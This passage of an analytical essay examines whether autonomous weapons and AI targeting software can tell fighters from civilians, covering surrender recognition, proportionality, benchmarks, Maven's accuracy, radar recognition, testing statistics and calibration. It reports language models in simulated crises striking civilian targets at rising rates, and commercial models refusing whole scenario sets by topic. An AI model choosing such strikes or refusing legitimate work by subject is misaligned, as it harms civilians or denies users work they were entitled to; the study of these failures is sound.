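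The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a checker could always determine this. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes another program's code and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if it ran on its own code. If the prediction is "stops", the contrary program loops for ever, and if the prediction is "never stops", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, either prediction is false, so no such checker can exist.

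Englert and colleagues then connect the two problems. Software for the switch could simulate another program for a number of steps that depends on the input, and throw the switch if that program stops. A guard who could always tell whether the software would ever throw the switch could also tell whether the other program would ever stop, which is impossible. In the military version, terrorists have hijacked convoys of self-driving cars, and drones land on the cars to inspect the software. The drones must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

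The theorem is sound, but the problem of the pickup on the dirt road is very different. A soldier at a checkpoint has to judge what a driver is likely to do in the next half minute, not predict what a piece of code would do for every possible input. The proof assumes unlimited time, so it doesn't apply when time is limited. In principle, it doesn't apply when memory is limited either, because a computer with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat itself. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so combinatorial growth still makes the problem difficult in practice.

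A machine can also avoid wrongful attacks by accepting more misses. A drone could test one input after another and attack only after finding one that makes the convoy's software act maliciously. It would never attack a safe convoy, but it would keep testing that convoy forever. It would eventually find the trigger in any malicious convoy, but perhaps too late to prevent a crash. The theorem rules out a program that is always right, but not one that holds fire whenever it is unsure. Wood's rule of treating everyone as a civilian until they join the fighting works the same way.

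Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether a human guard would do better than a machine. If a computer could in principle imitate human reasoning, the theorem applies to the guard too. A critic who wants to exempt the guard must show that human minds can do something no computer can, and the halting problem is no evidence of that. Programmers often miss hidden faults when they inspect unfamiliar code. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a soldier to a machine.

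The paper also concedes that the impossible cases may be rare and contrived, and that even defining a "typical" case is surprisingly difficult. Even so, it sensibly recommends that developers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. This is possible because the theorem rules out a universal checker, but a developer can still write a particular program in a way that allows a proof. Such a proof would only be as good as the specification, and nobody has a formal specification of "civilian". The paper also warns that governments might cite the theorem to excuse unlawful killings as unavoidable errors.

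### What it would take to settle Sharkey's conjecture

Sharkey's conjecture remains undecided, and nobody can prove it until someone states the problem precisely. A proof would have to show that every method fails, even if it is allowed to approximate, use knowledge of the task and make as many mistakes as a soldier does. The results on visual matching and line drawings are far from showing this, because they concern exact answers in the worst case. The difficulty also largely disappears when the target is specified in advance or the images have ordinary limits.

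The successes of neural networks do not refute the conjecture either. These programs can recognise many combinations of features they have never seen, so the number of combinations alone does not make recognition impossible. But Sharkey was writing about using common sense and awareness of the battlefield to discriminate between fighters and civilians, which is a much larger task than recognising a truck in new light. Refuting the conjecture would require not a theorem but a system that matched competent soldiers on that whole task, in situations that neither its designers nor its testers had chosen.

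A government deciding whether to field a weapon can use combinatorial growth to judge the developer's evidence, though not to prove that the weapon must fail. If tests covered 10,000 of a million feature combinations, the government can treat accuracy on that 1% as a reliable guide to the rest only if the developer can show that the network generalizes to new combinations.

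## Whether sensor data contain enough to judge a situation

Even a network that generalised perfectly to new combinations of features would have only its sensor data to work from. A system can misjudge a situation because it fails to work out an answer that is in the data, or because the data do not contain the answer. In the first case, software analysing a video of men lowering a bucket on a rope might mistake the rope for a detonator cable. Better training or a faster computer may correct that error, but neither can supply information that the sensor did not record.

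One way to tell whether a system misjudged a situation because its sensor data were insufficient is to show the same data to knowledgeable people and give them plenty of time. The data were sufficient if these people reliably reach the right answer, and probably insufficient if they are right no more often than someone who has not seen the data.

### Armed men beside a well

A drone films four men with rifles at a roadside at dusk. Two sit on a low wall, one leans on a motorcycle and one watches the road. They may be fighters manning a checkpoint, who are lawful targets, or villagers guarding a well against thieves, who are protected. Carrying a rifle does not make a civilian a lawful target, and guarding a well against thieves is not taking part in the war.

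Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by finding every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Anyone carrying a gun would match. The rule might therefore work where only soldiers carry guns, but not in a district where farmers carry them too.

Probability theory shows exactly what is missing. The odds that the men are fighters, after someone has seen the image, are

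odds before the image × (chance of this image if they are fighters ÷ chance of this image if they are villagers).

If the image is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Suppose that three in ten such groups in the district are fighters (an invented figure). A person or machine with only this image should still put the chance that the group are fighters at 30%. Over many such images, any method will be wrong at least 30% of the time, and the only way to reach that minimum is to always answer "villagers", which misses every fighter.

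Other information could change the odds, as these invented examples show:

| Further information | Possible source | How it bears on the case | Chance that they are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The men unloaded mortar tubes two hours ago | Earlier footage | 50 times as likely for fighters | 96% |
| People keep arriving with water cans | Watching for longer | 5 times as likely for villagers | 8% |
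| The village head says he posted them there | A telephone call | 10 times as likely for villagers | 4% |
| The motorcycle has been there since morning | Earlier footage | Equally likely for both | 30% |

The motorcycle example shows that more data does not always provide more information. Another camera frame could show the mortar tubes or the water cans, but the village head's account has to come from a person. Even confirming the well would not rule out a lawful target, because fighters guard wells too, and a member of an armed group may be a lawful target while doing so. Records of group membership or a building's use can also be out of date, as one was at Minab in Iran, where a strike hit a school.

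### Recognising surrender

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, assumes that a weapon can distinguish military objects from civilian ones, and asks whether it could also recognize when enemy soldiers it is tracking surrender, which changes their status as targets. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, since people can, but in 2015 he expected the task to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

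The machine first has to detect the signal of surrender. Finding a soldier in an image is much easier than recognizing that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up, perhaps through smoke. This is the part of the argument that technical progress is most likely to weaken.

An automated targeting system then has to understand what a surrender signal means in context. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Signals vary between countries, and the two sides may not share conventions. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising a soldier's intentions to stop fighting and accept capture, to let the enemy see this, and to make it unreasonable for the enemy to overlook it.

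Finally, the machine has to tell real surrender from feigned surrender. Feigning surrender is a form of perfidy, the abuse of the law's protections to gain a military advantage. If a drone always breaks off its attack when soldiers raise their hands, they can pretend to surrender until it leaves and then resume fighting. Before attacking the same unit the next time it signals surrender, the drone's software would have to establish that both surrenders were false. Sparrow adds that a drone probably cannot take prisoners. Soldiers who surrender to it sincerely may therefore be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a while if nobody comes to capture them, and the drone's side may mistake this for perfidy.

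Engineers can program the convention about tank turrets, and a better camera may show whether a man has dropped his rifle. But sincere and feigned surrenders can look identical, so the image often doesn't contain the information needed to judge the situation.

Arkin replies that human soldiers miss surrenders too, and that a machine that missed fewer would save lives. Sparrow accepts that this standard suits people who judge the rules of war by their consequences. Others may expect a machine to match a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, or even to be nearly perfect, since machines have no obvious upper limit on their ability to recognise things. Sparrow does not choose between these standards.

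Heller's point that the legal test is a visible sign is a better reply. Additional Protocol I protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A machine could treat every clear signal as sincere until the person broke those conditions. The army would sometimes be fooled, but soldiers who meant to surrender would live, and a false surrender is less serious when it endangers an uncrewed weapon than when it endangers a platoon. The rule would not help soldiers whose signal the machine failed to detect or recognize.

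Sparrow also considers surrender beacons, radio devices that would send an internationally agreed signal of surrender that weapons could detect. Ships and tanks could carry one, but insurgents probably would not. Weapons would still have to recognise a white flag unless states stopped accepting every other way of surrendering. He prefers to confine the weapons to settings where surrender is easy to recognise or rarely arises, such as combat between aircraft, which have no widely agreed way to surrender.

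### The easy and hard proportionality problems

Sharkey divides proportionality into an "easy" problem and a "hard" one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a munition so that it harms as few civilians as possible. The US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. In his example, a strike near a school with 200 children might kill 50 instead of all of them if the software picked a different bomb.

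The hard problem is whether to attack there at all. A strike that kills 50 people instead of 200 may still kill far too many for the military advantage. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article that repeats the distinction, calls the list of questions behind this decision "open-ended". One of them is whether the strike will turn the local population against the army.

Choosing the less deadly of two bombs is easy for software only when someone has supplied the right facts. To estimate the deaths from each bomb, the software can multiply each person's chance of being present by the chance that the bomb would kill them, then add up the results. If its records describe a school with children inside as an empty warehouse, the arithmetic will be correct, but the estimate will be zero for both bombs and give no basis for choosing the smaller one.

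The hard problem also depends on facts outside the image, such as the commander's plan and the enemy's reserves. An officer can enter these into a decision-support system, but a weapon launched hours earlier may be using an outdated plan. Even complete information would not settle how many civilian deaths a given advantage is worth, because that is a question of value. Sharkey calls this a qualitative and subjective human decision and wants accountable commanders to make it.

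### Testing the claim about common sense

Sharkey also argued in 2012 that machines lacked common-sense reasoning and awareness of the battlefield. Researchers can now test part of that claim with vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words.

*Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general-purpose models on 18,431 multiple-choice questions about drone images. In one example, a model has to combine the ducks, the fences, the layout and signs of human activity to explain why all the ducks in a scene have gathered in the pond. The human scores used for comparison came from four people, who could zoom in on the images.

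| Task | Random guessing | Best general-purpose model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an activity or situation | 20% | 79% | 97% |
| Explaining the cause of something | 20% | 76% | 97% |
| Combining two views taken at the same time | 20% | 70% | 99% |
| Judging headings, turns and relative positions | 25% | 36% | 96% |

The first two rows of the table show that machines have some common sense. Without the images, three of the models averaged only 27% on inferring situations, so the wording of the questions revealed little about the answers. But the models scored well below people who had the same images, so most of their errors were failures to see or reason rather than a lack of information.

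The models did worst on facts that matter at a checkpoint. In a closer analysis of five models, Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recognised only about 5% of U-turns and the other four recognised none. A driver who turns back is usually doing what the guards want, but a system that reports him as driving straight on may make him look like an attacker.

Many errors that look like bad reasoning may start with a missed detail. About 90% of the regions relevant to the questions covered less than 1% of the image. Perception and reasoning scores were strongly correlated across the 22 models (0.95), but this could be because larger models are better at both. Wu and colleagues found firmer evidence when they trained a small model on one perception task at a time and its reasoning scores improved in 11 of 12 comparisons.

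The gap between models and people may be smaller on ordinary images, because the researchers tried the questions on a group of small models and discarded those that most of the group could answer. Some of the evaluated models also had stronger successors by October 2026. The scenes were civilian, and none of the questions was about whether anyone was a lawful target.

### Tests of military judgement

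In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested military judgement with text alone. They gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with country names removed. Three military lawyers wrote checklists for legal compliance, and three AI models applied them. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 92% of the legal constraints, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied with 31%.

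The models did worse in the settings where a fighter is hardest to identify. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of Claude's tactical decisions fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, and from 0.93 in wars between states to 0.81 in insurgencies. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all legal violations, more than any other kind. Proportionality is hard to judge, and the lawyers had turned it into a checklist based on past cases, so the scores measure agreement with the lawyers' judgement. The three AI judges were also among the nine models tested, and they came first, second and fourth for compliance. The checklists limit favouritism, but independent human grading would be more convincing.

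Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which models made decisions over many turns. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 all chose some civilian targets, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average civilian harm the models accepted per strike, on Drinkall's own scale, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of single decisions could not have revealed that increase. These models are now old, but their failure is informative because they had no blurred image to misread, and poor judgement alone was enough to produce attacks on civilians.

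### What the tests cannot show about missing information

High scores on these tests would not solve the problem of the men at the well. Every *Drone-PUR* question has one designated answer, the option that the visible evidence supports best. Reviewers checked for ambiguity, and a panel kept a disputed question only if all its members agreed that the image supported the answer. These rules are sensible for a test of reasoning, but they exclude questions whose right answer is "the image does not show this".

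An experiment by Wu and colleagues comes close to testing this problem. They covered up to four important details in an image with grey patches and asked the models the same questions again. Accuracy fell steadily as they covered more details, but fell much less when they covered unimportant areas of the same size. On questions that combined ordinary and thermal images, two models scored 4 to 5 percentage points lower with four details covered than with no image at all, apparently because what remained visible misled them. The models had to choose one of the options, so the experiment does not show whether they could have recognised that something was missing.

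Li and colleagues removed between 20% and 80% of the sentences in their scenarios, or replaced facts with contradictory reports. They describe the effect of systematic information loss as catastrophic. Some decline is inevitable, because no one can recover a fact that was never stated. A more useful test would measure whether a model asks for the missing fact or delays the attack. Their tactical score covers target selection, use of resources, timing and protecting one's own forces. A model might earn credit for waiting under timing, but the score has no separate category for asking for information.

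Refusing to answer is a poor substitute for recognising uncertainty. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, even though the names had been removed, but none of the nine models refused any scenario from the former Soviet region. The commercial models apparently reacted to the subject rather than to how much they knew.

### Waiting, looking again, asking and holding fire

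A soldier or machine that lacks a decisive fact can wait for it, look from another position, ask someone or hold fire. The choice depends partly on the weapon.

| Weapon or system | Wait | Look from elsewhere | Ask a person | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo that nobody can recall | No | No | No | No |
| Phalanx gun facing a missile | For seconds at most | No | Rarely in time | Yes, at the ship's risk |
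| Harpy, before it dives | While its fuel lasts | Yes, but it detects only radar signals | Its automated attack has no such step | Yes |
| Armed drone with a working radio link | While its fuel lasts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-support system | Until people need its advice | By requesting other sensors | Yes | It can advise against an attack |

Waiting is the best option for Arkin's robot, which risks only itself. At the well, after an hour it might detect people with water cans, or only four men sitting on a wall. The fighters might also leave and attack someone else.

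A second viewpoint can reveal objects hidden from the first, but the software has to combine the views. Wu and colleagues trained a model on drone imagery and found that its accuracy on reasoning questions was about 10 percentage points higher with two views than with the better single view. The untrained version gained much less from paired images, and in a few tasks the extra image made it slightly worse. *AeroGround* (2026) points out that most tests of models on drone imagery use only aerial views, although many real tasks also require observations from the ground.

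A remote operator who sees only the same video can offer a second judgement but no new facts. To add facts, he must know something else or be able to telephone the village head. Suchman's guard at the checkpoint can ask the driver. Sparrow adds that requiring permission for every attack would give up speed and the ability to work without a radio link, two main advantages of autonomous weapons. A drone without a link also cannot consult a large model in a distant data centre. Even after compression to save memory, the small models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop took at least 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. Compression also cut Llama's legal compliance from 31% to 7.5%.

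A person of doubtful status counts as a civilian under the rule, which means holding fire. To apply the rule, a machine needs a measure of doubt about legal status, which differs from doubt about what is in the image. A classifier could correctly report with 99% confidence that the four men have rifles, even if nothing in its data shows whether they are fighters.

If a weapon can do none of these things after launch, someone has to obtain the missing facts beforehand. Sparrow says a weapon is on a "tight leash" when it flies briefly towards targets that a person has just observed. An American Mk 48 torpedo may run for forty minutes at its longest range, according to unclassified figures. If the enemy ship surrenders during that time, Sparrow regards sinking it as a tragedy but not a war crime.

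Sparrow is less sure about a weapon on a "long leash", such as an underwater drone sent to attack all military ships in a wide area. Schmitt holds the person who launches such a weapon responsible for its attacks, and on that view a low enough risk of hitting a surrendered ship may be acceptable. Sparrow replies that attackers may owe precautions to the particular people they are about to kill, and here nobody has checked whether those people have surrendered, but he remains undecided. His objection is strongest when the weapon cannot recognise surrender, because more time at sea then gives it more chances to attack a surrendered ship without making it any better at avoiding that mistake.

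Short time limits, which supporters of narrow use favour, therefore reduce how long a weapon can observe before it strikes. A drone with two hours of fuel can watch the well until someone comes for water, but a munition that must strike within ten minutes cannot wait that long, so the person who launches it has to find out about the well first.

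## Whether measured recognition rates hold in combat

Armed forces test how often a drone's software recognises what passes in front of its camera, and a few of the results have become public. Most of these show recognition getting much worse when the place, weather or viewing angle differs from the training images.

### The published figures

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, says the analysts were working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data came largely from deserts.

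Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the programme, as reported in the review *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The people in the Philippine images were walking in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

The 2021 US Air Force result concerns an experimental program for finding surface-to-surface missiles. According to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slant, then data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. Simpson was describing a test, although Military Times refers to "real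 conditions".

Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center makes semi-autonomous drones for the front in Ukraine, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the targets are camouflaged.

| System | Reported result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | About 60% correct (analysts 84%) | Tests, overall |
| Maven | Under 30% correct | Bad weather or poor visibility |
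| Maven models | 70%, falling to 30% | Afghanistan, then the Philippines |
| Air Force experiment | About 25% correct at 90% confidence | New sensor, steeper angle, several missiles |
| Ukrainian drones | Less than half of targets | Camouflaged targets at the front |

None of these figures are reported with the number of trials, so small differences between them are meaningless. If Simpson's 25% stood for 5 correct answers out of 20, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Even 49% is far below 90%, so his main point still holds. Matviyuk's estimate is even less precise, but he sells these drones and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

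### What "60% correct" leaves out

The 60% for Maven seems to be a hit rate, the share of real objects that the software finds. Matviyuk's "less than half" is also a hit rate. Neither figure measures how often the software marks a civilian vehicle as a military one.

The little evidence on false detections is discouraging. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of the software's detections were wrong when the Maven team first took it to Somalia in 2017. *Point, click, destroy* says that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Suppose that 100 square kilometres contain 50 military vehicles and the software finds 30 of them. At that rate, it would also make 1,000 false detections, so only about 3% of its detections would be correct.

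Many false detections are easy for a person to reject. Early Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, rocks as buildings. Mislabelling a farm truck as a rocket launcher is more dangerous because the label is believable.

Testers also have to decide whether to score each video frame or each object. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first Maven software judged each frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off. If the software recognised a truck in six frames out of ten, testers could count that as a 60% score or as one truck found.

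The comparison with analysts leaves out speed. In one case from Manson's book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. Most imagery is also never reviewed by an analyst. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes the technology chief of a satellite company, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. For images that nobody would otherwise examine, software that finds 60% of the objects is a large improvement. At the point of attack, a person could examine the image, so the analysts' 84% is the right comparison there.

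### Newer reports measure speed

The Maven figures are at least two years old, and the software has had far more training since. Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe how fast it has become. CSIS says Maven Smart System has improved "dramatically" since exercises in 2023 and 2024, when about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But this platform gathers data and passes targets along, and CSIS distinguishes it from the recognition models that feed it. If those models make wrong detections, a better platform can deliver them faster.

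Officials also report progress in terms of speed. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, told a conference that one unit's time from sensing a target to engaging it had fallen from hours to minutes, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official says the best measure of a year's progress is how quickly the models run, and that the delay improved by 80% in that time.

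Evidence about accuracy exists, but it is hard to access. NGA has set up a process to accredit models against criteria that include accuracy and reliability. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that two models had passed, one of them from Maven. In February 2026 the DoD Inspector General listed a joint evaluation of how NGA had integrated Maven, but the report is classified and has no redacted version.

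The remaining public judgements are impressions. AFCEA reported that a deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps gave Maven Smart System a "C" in 2024. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon was developing, although the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She blamed the recognition itself, but also late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, says that US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people despite major advances in computer vision. Maven's models may well recognise more than 60% of objects by now, but no public measurement shows it.

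### Why the rates fall

All the drops in the table involve distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Standard testing practice can conceal this shift. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) explains that developers commonly split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. If every image came from a desert, the test images also show desert, and the score doesn't measure performance in jungle.

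Any overall rate also depends on the mixture of conditions in the test:

overall rate = sum over all conditions of (share of images in that condition × rate in that condition).

Suppose a fifth of the images in Maven's tests showed bad conditions and the software identified 30% of those correctly. It would need to identify 67.5% of the rest correctly to reach 60% overall. In a winter when half the images are bad, the same software would score about 49%, even though its accuracy on each kind of image had not changed.

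Some shifts come from the place or the sensor, such as jungle, snow or a steeper viewing angle. In tests that Manson describes, sea spray on the lens of a drone boat interrupted the tracking of ships. War itself causes other shifts. Maven's models struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, because the training images showed intact tanks. The correct label can also change while the image stays the same. In Colijn and Podar's example, an army changes its uniforms, and a model that still recognises the old ones perfectly gives wrong answers.

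An opponent also creates shifts deliberately, as with the hay bales and tarpaulin in the earlier example. Camouflage increases misses by making targets resemble their background, and decoys increase false detections by resembling targets. Matviyuk says automatic targeting works well in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged", which suggests that his drones would score much better against a moving column than against the same vehicles dug in. The published figures don't show how far the analysts' 84% would fall against camouflaged targets.

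Training on more varied images often helps models recognise targets in new conditions. In early 2022 the Americans supporting Ukraine gathered new satellite images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv and had companies retrain the models on them overnight, after which the models began to find tanks. But a single model might need 10,000 labelled images, and the most important objects are the hardest to photograph. Few people outside China can photograph a Chinese missile launcher from every side, as developers of driverless cars can with pedestrians. When the Maven team wanted to train software to hunt submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission.

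Artificial examples can fill some of the gap. Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting Plastic Butterfly Landmines from the Air* describes how researchers who wanted to detect small plastic mines from the air printed and painted replicas for about a dollar each. A mine is small and has a fixed shape, but replicating a launcher under a net, half hidden in a barn, requires guessing how the enemy will hide it.

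### Ten vehicles seen by radar

Radar recognition shows the problem under controlled conditions. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes received along an aircraft's path into an image. It works at night and through cloud, but the image consists mostly of bright points where metal corners and edges reflect the beam back, and these points appear, vanish and move as the viewing angle changes. Images of one tank from different angles can therefore differ more than images of two tanks from the same angle.

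The standard data set is MSTAR, which the US military collected in the 1990s. In the usual test, researchers train software on images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, a truck and a bulldozer, taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees. They then test it on images of the same ten types taken at 15 degrees, a setup called "standard operating conditions". Tests under "extended operating conditions" involve larger differences between the training and test images, such as a bigger change in angle or different equipment fitted to the vehicle.

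Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, reported results for both:

| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Standard conditions, ten types | 99.1% |
| Vehicles with different equipment fitted | 98.9% |
| Different versions of the same vehicles | 98.6% |
| Radar looking down at 30 degrees instead of 17 | 96.1% |

These scores are excellent, but the error rate is more than four times as high at 30 degrees as under standard conditions. The extended tests were also easier in one respect, because the network had only four types to choose from. Methods that score above 95% at 30 degrees have often fallen to near 70% at 45 degrees.

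Cover is harder to study with MSTAR because the public images show vehicles in the open. Researchers usually simulate it by blanking out part of the image. This removes some of the vehicle's echoes but doesn't add those of a net or branches, which may be just as confusing.

Near-perfect scores on MSTAR may also come partly from the ground around the vehicles. The radar recorded each type in a limited number of places, so test images of a type have backgrounds similar to those in its training images. Weijie Li and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR Target Recognition*, measured how much each part of the image contributed to a network's answer and found that networks of several designs relied on the background to some degree. A network that had learned to associate the T-72 with one field would still score 99% under standard conditions,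 but might fail to recognize the tank in a different field.

*ATRNet-STAR*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), contains more than 190,000 radar images of 40 vehicle types in varied scenes, about ten times as many images as MSTAR. Researchers can use it to train on some scenes and test on others, which MSTAR hardly allows. But the team that collected the images still chose the vehicles and where to park them, and nobody was trying to hide them.

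### Parnas on specifications and reliability

A network that scores 99% on MSTAR meets its developers' specification. David Parnas, a computer scientist whom Suchman cites, distinguished between correct software, which meets its specification, and reliable software, which works acceptably in the conditions in which it is used. A program can violate its specification in ways that don't matter, or meet it exactly and still kill people because the specification left something out.

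During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its American crew fired, killing both airmen. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the Royal Air Force inquiry blamed several factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, its rules for firing and the jet's failure to broadcast its identity. Software can apply a classification rule correctly and still make this error if a friendly aircraft meets the rule's criteria for a missile.

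Parnas applied this kind of reasoning to weapons in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on the computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he argued that nobody could trust the system's software because its designers could not know the characteristics of the targets and decoys in advance, nobody could test it realistically before a war, and the battle would be too short for anyone to correct it.

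Maven is only partly comparable to a missile shield, because armed forces use Maven every day and can retrain its models between operations, as they did in Ukraine, whereas a missile shield would have had to work the first time. The argument applies better to an autonomous weapon held back for a war with China, which may not be tested realistically until it is first used.

Recognition software also lacks the detailed specification that Parnas had in mind. Developers use a set of labelled examples instead, and the software passes if it agrees with enough of the labels. They can state how well it performs on those examples, but its reliability in combat depends on how closely the examples resemble what it encounters there.

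### What error-free trials can prove

Suppose software has a true error rate of *p*, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below some limit, they need enough trials that software at the limit would pass without an error only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Evaluation of Safety-Critical Software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) uses the same reasoning to calculate the probability that software which fails once in a thousand uses will pass a given number of tests.

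| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | About 47 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

In the earlier example of hostile vehicles on a road, nine in ten flags would be correct only if the software mislabelled no more than about one in a thousand civilian vehicles. To show that the error rate was that low, testers would have to film about 3,000 civilian vehicles with no false flags.

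The trials have to be independent. Three thousand frames of one parked tractor are closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever causes an error in the first frame will probably cause one in the rest. The trials also have to be representative of use, which is harder. Three thousand error-free trials in summer don't bound the error rate in snow, so testers must repeat the trials for every condition that changes how the software performs, which means 12,000 vehicles if four kinds of weather matter.

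The rule sets an upper limit on the error rate and doesn't estimate the true rate. Software that has passed 300 trials may be wrong only once in a million times, but only more trials could show that. No army tests each recruit on 3,000 vehicles, so a defender of machines could fairly complain of a double standard. But a recruit's mistakes affect one checkpoint, whereas every copy of a classifier shares its faults. Testing one classifier thoroughly also takes less work than testing thousands of soldiers, since testers can run the same recordings through it overnight.

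Recorded trials still need someone to collect the recordings and judge whether they are realistic. At the Pentagon, an operational test office oversees such work. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A reorganisation had abolished the test office's senior deputy posts, and the office had missed a reporting deadline set by Congress. This does not show that any particular test was poor, but it makes it harder to assume that thorough testing is taking place but is classified. According to the Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI*, many claims about the technology's effectiveness "remain untested".

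### Calibration

A system with a high error rate is less dangerous if its confidence scores are accurate. A well-calibrated system is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. The Air Force program was badly calibrated. Of 100 detections it made with 90% confidence, 75 would have been wrong, rather than the expected 10.

Engineers can often correct overconfidence with a simple method called temperature scaling. A network produces a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by the same number, greater than 1, before the conversion, which brings the probabilities closer together. With two labels, a gap of 2.2 between the scores gives a confidence of 90%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 75%. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss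 and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method cut the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from about 17% to about 1% for one network on a standard set of photographs.

But engineers choose the constant using images they already have. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested how well several ways of estimating confidence work when conditions change, by giving networks progressively more distorted images. Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary images did not reliably carry over to distorted ones. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks held up best.

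In targeting, calibration is therefore least dependable in a new environment, where an operator most needs it. A constant fitted in Afghanistan corrects the software's overconfidence there but may not correct it in a jungle. The army can refit the constant using labelled images from the new place, and this takes far fewer images than retraining, but it has none on its first day there.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

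Another approach is to have the software detect when an image is unlike its training data and then hold fire or refer the decision to a person. An ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of the classes it was trained on, so a network trained on the ten MSTAR vehicles would label a farm tractor as one of those ten.

Engineers can measure how far an image lies from the training images and have the software give no label beyond a set threshold. This often catches inputs that are very different, but it can also fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than the photographs they were trained on. Later methods have done better on that test, but subtle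 differences, such as that between a pickup carrying stovepipes and one carrying rocket tubes, remain harder to detect than large ones.

A strict threshold would stop the Air Force program from labelling anything seen by the new sensor, which would be the right outcome, but in Ukraine it might have shut Maven down for the whole first winter. An army under attack may prefer software that is right 30% of the time to software that gives no label, particularly if analysts check the results. A detector of unfamiliar images also doesn't help against a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar.

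### Testing combinations of conditions

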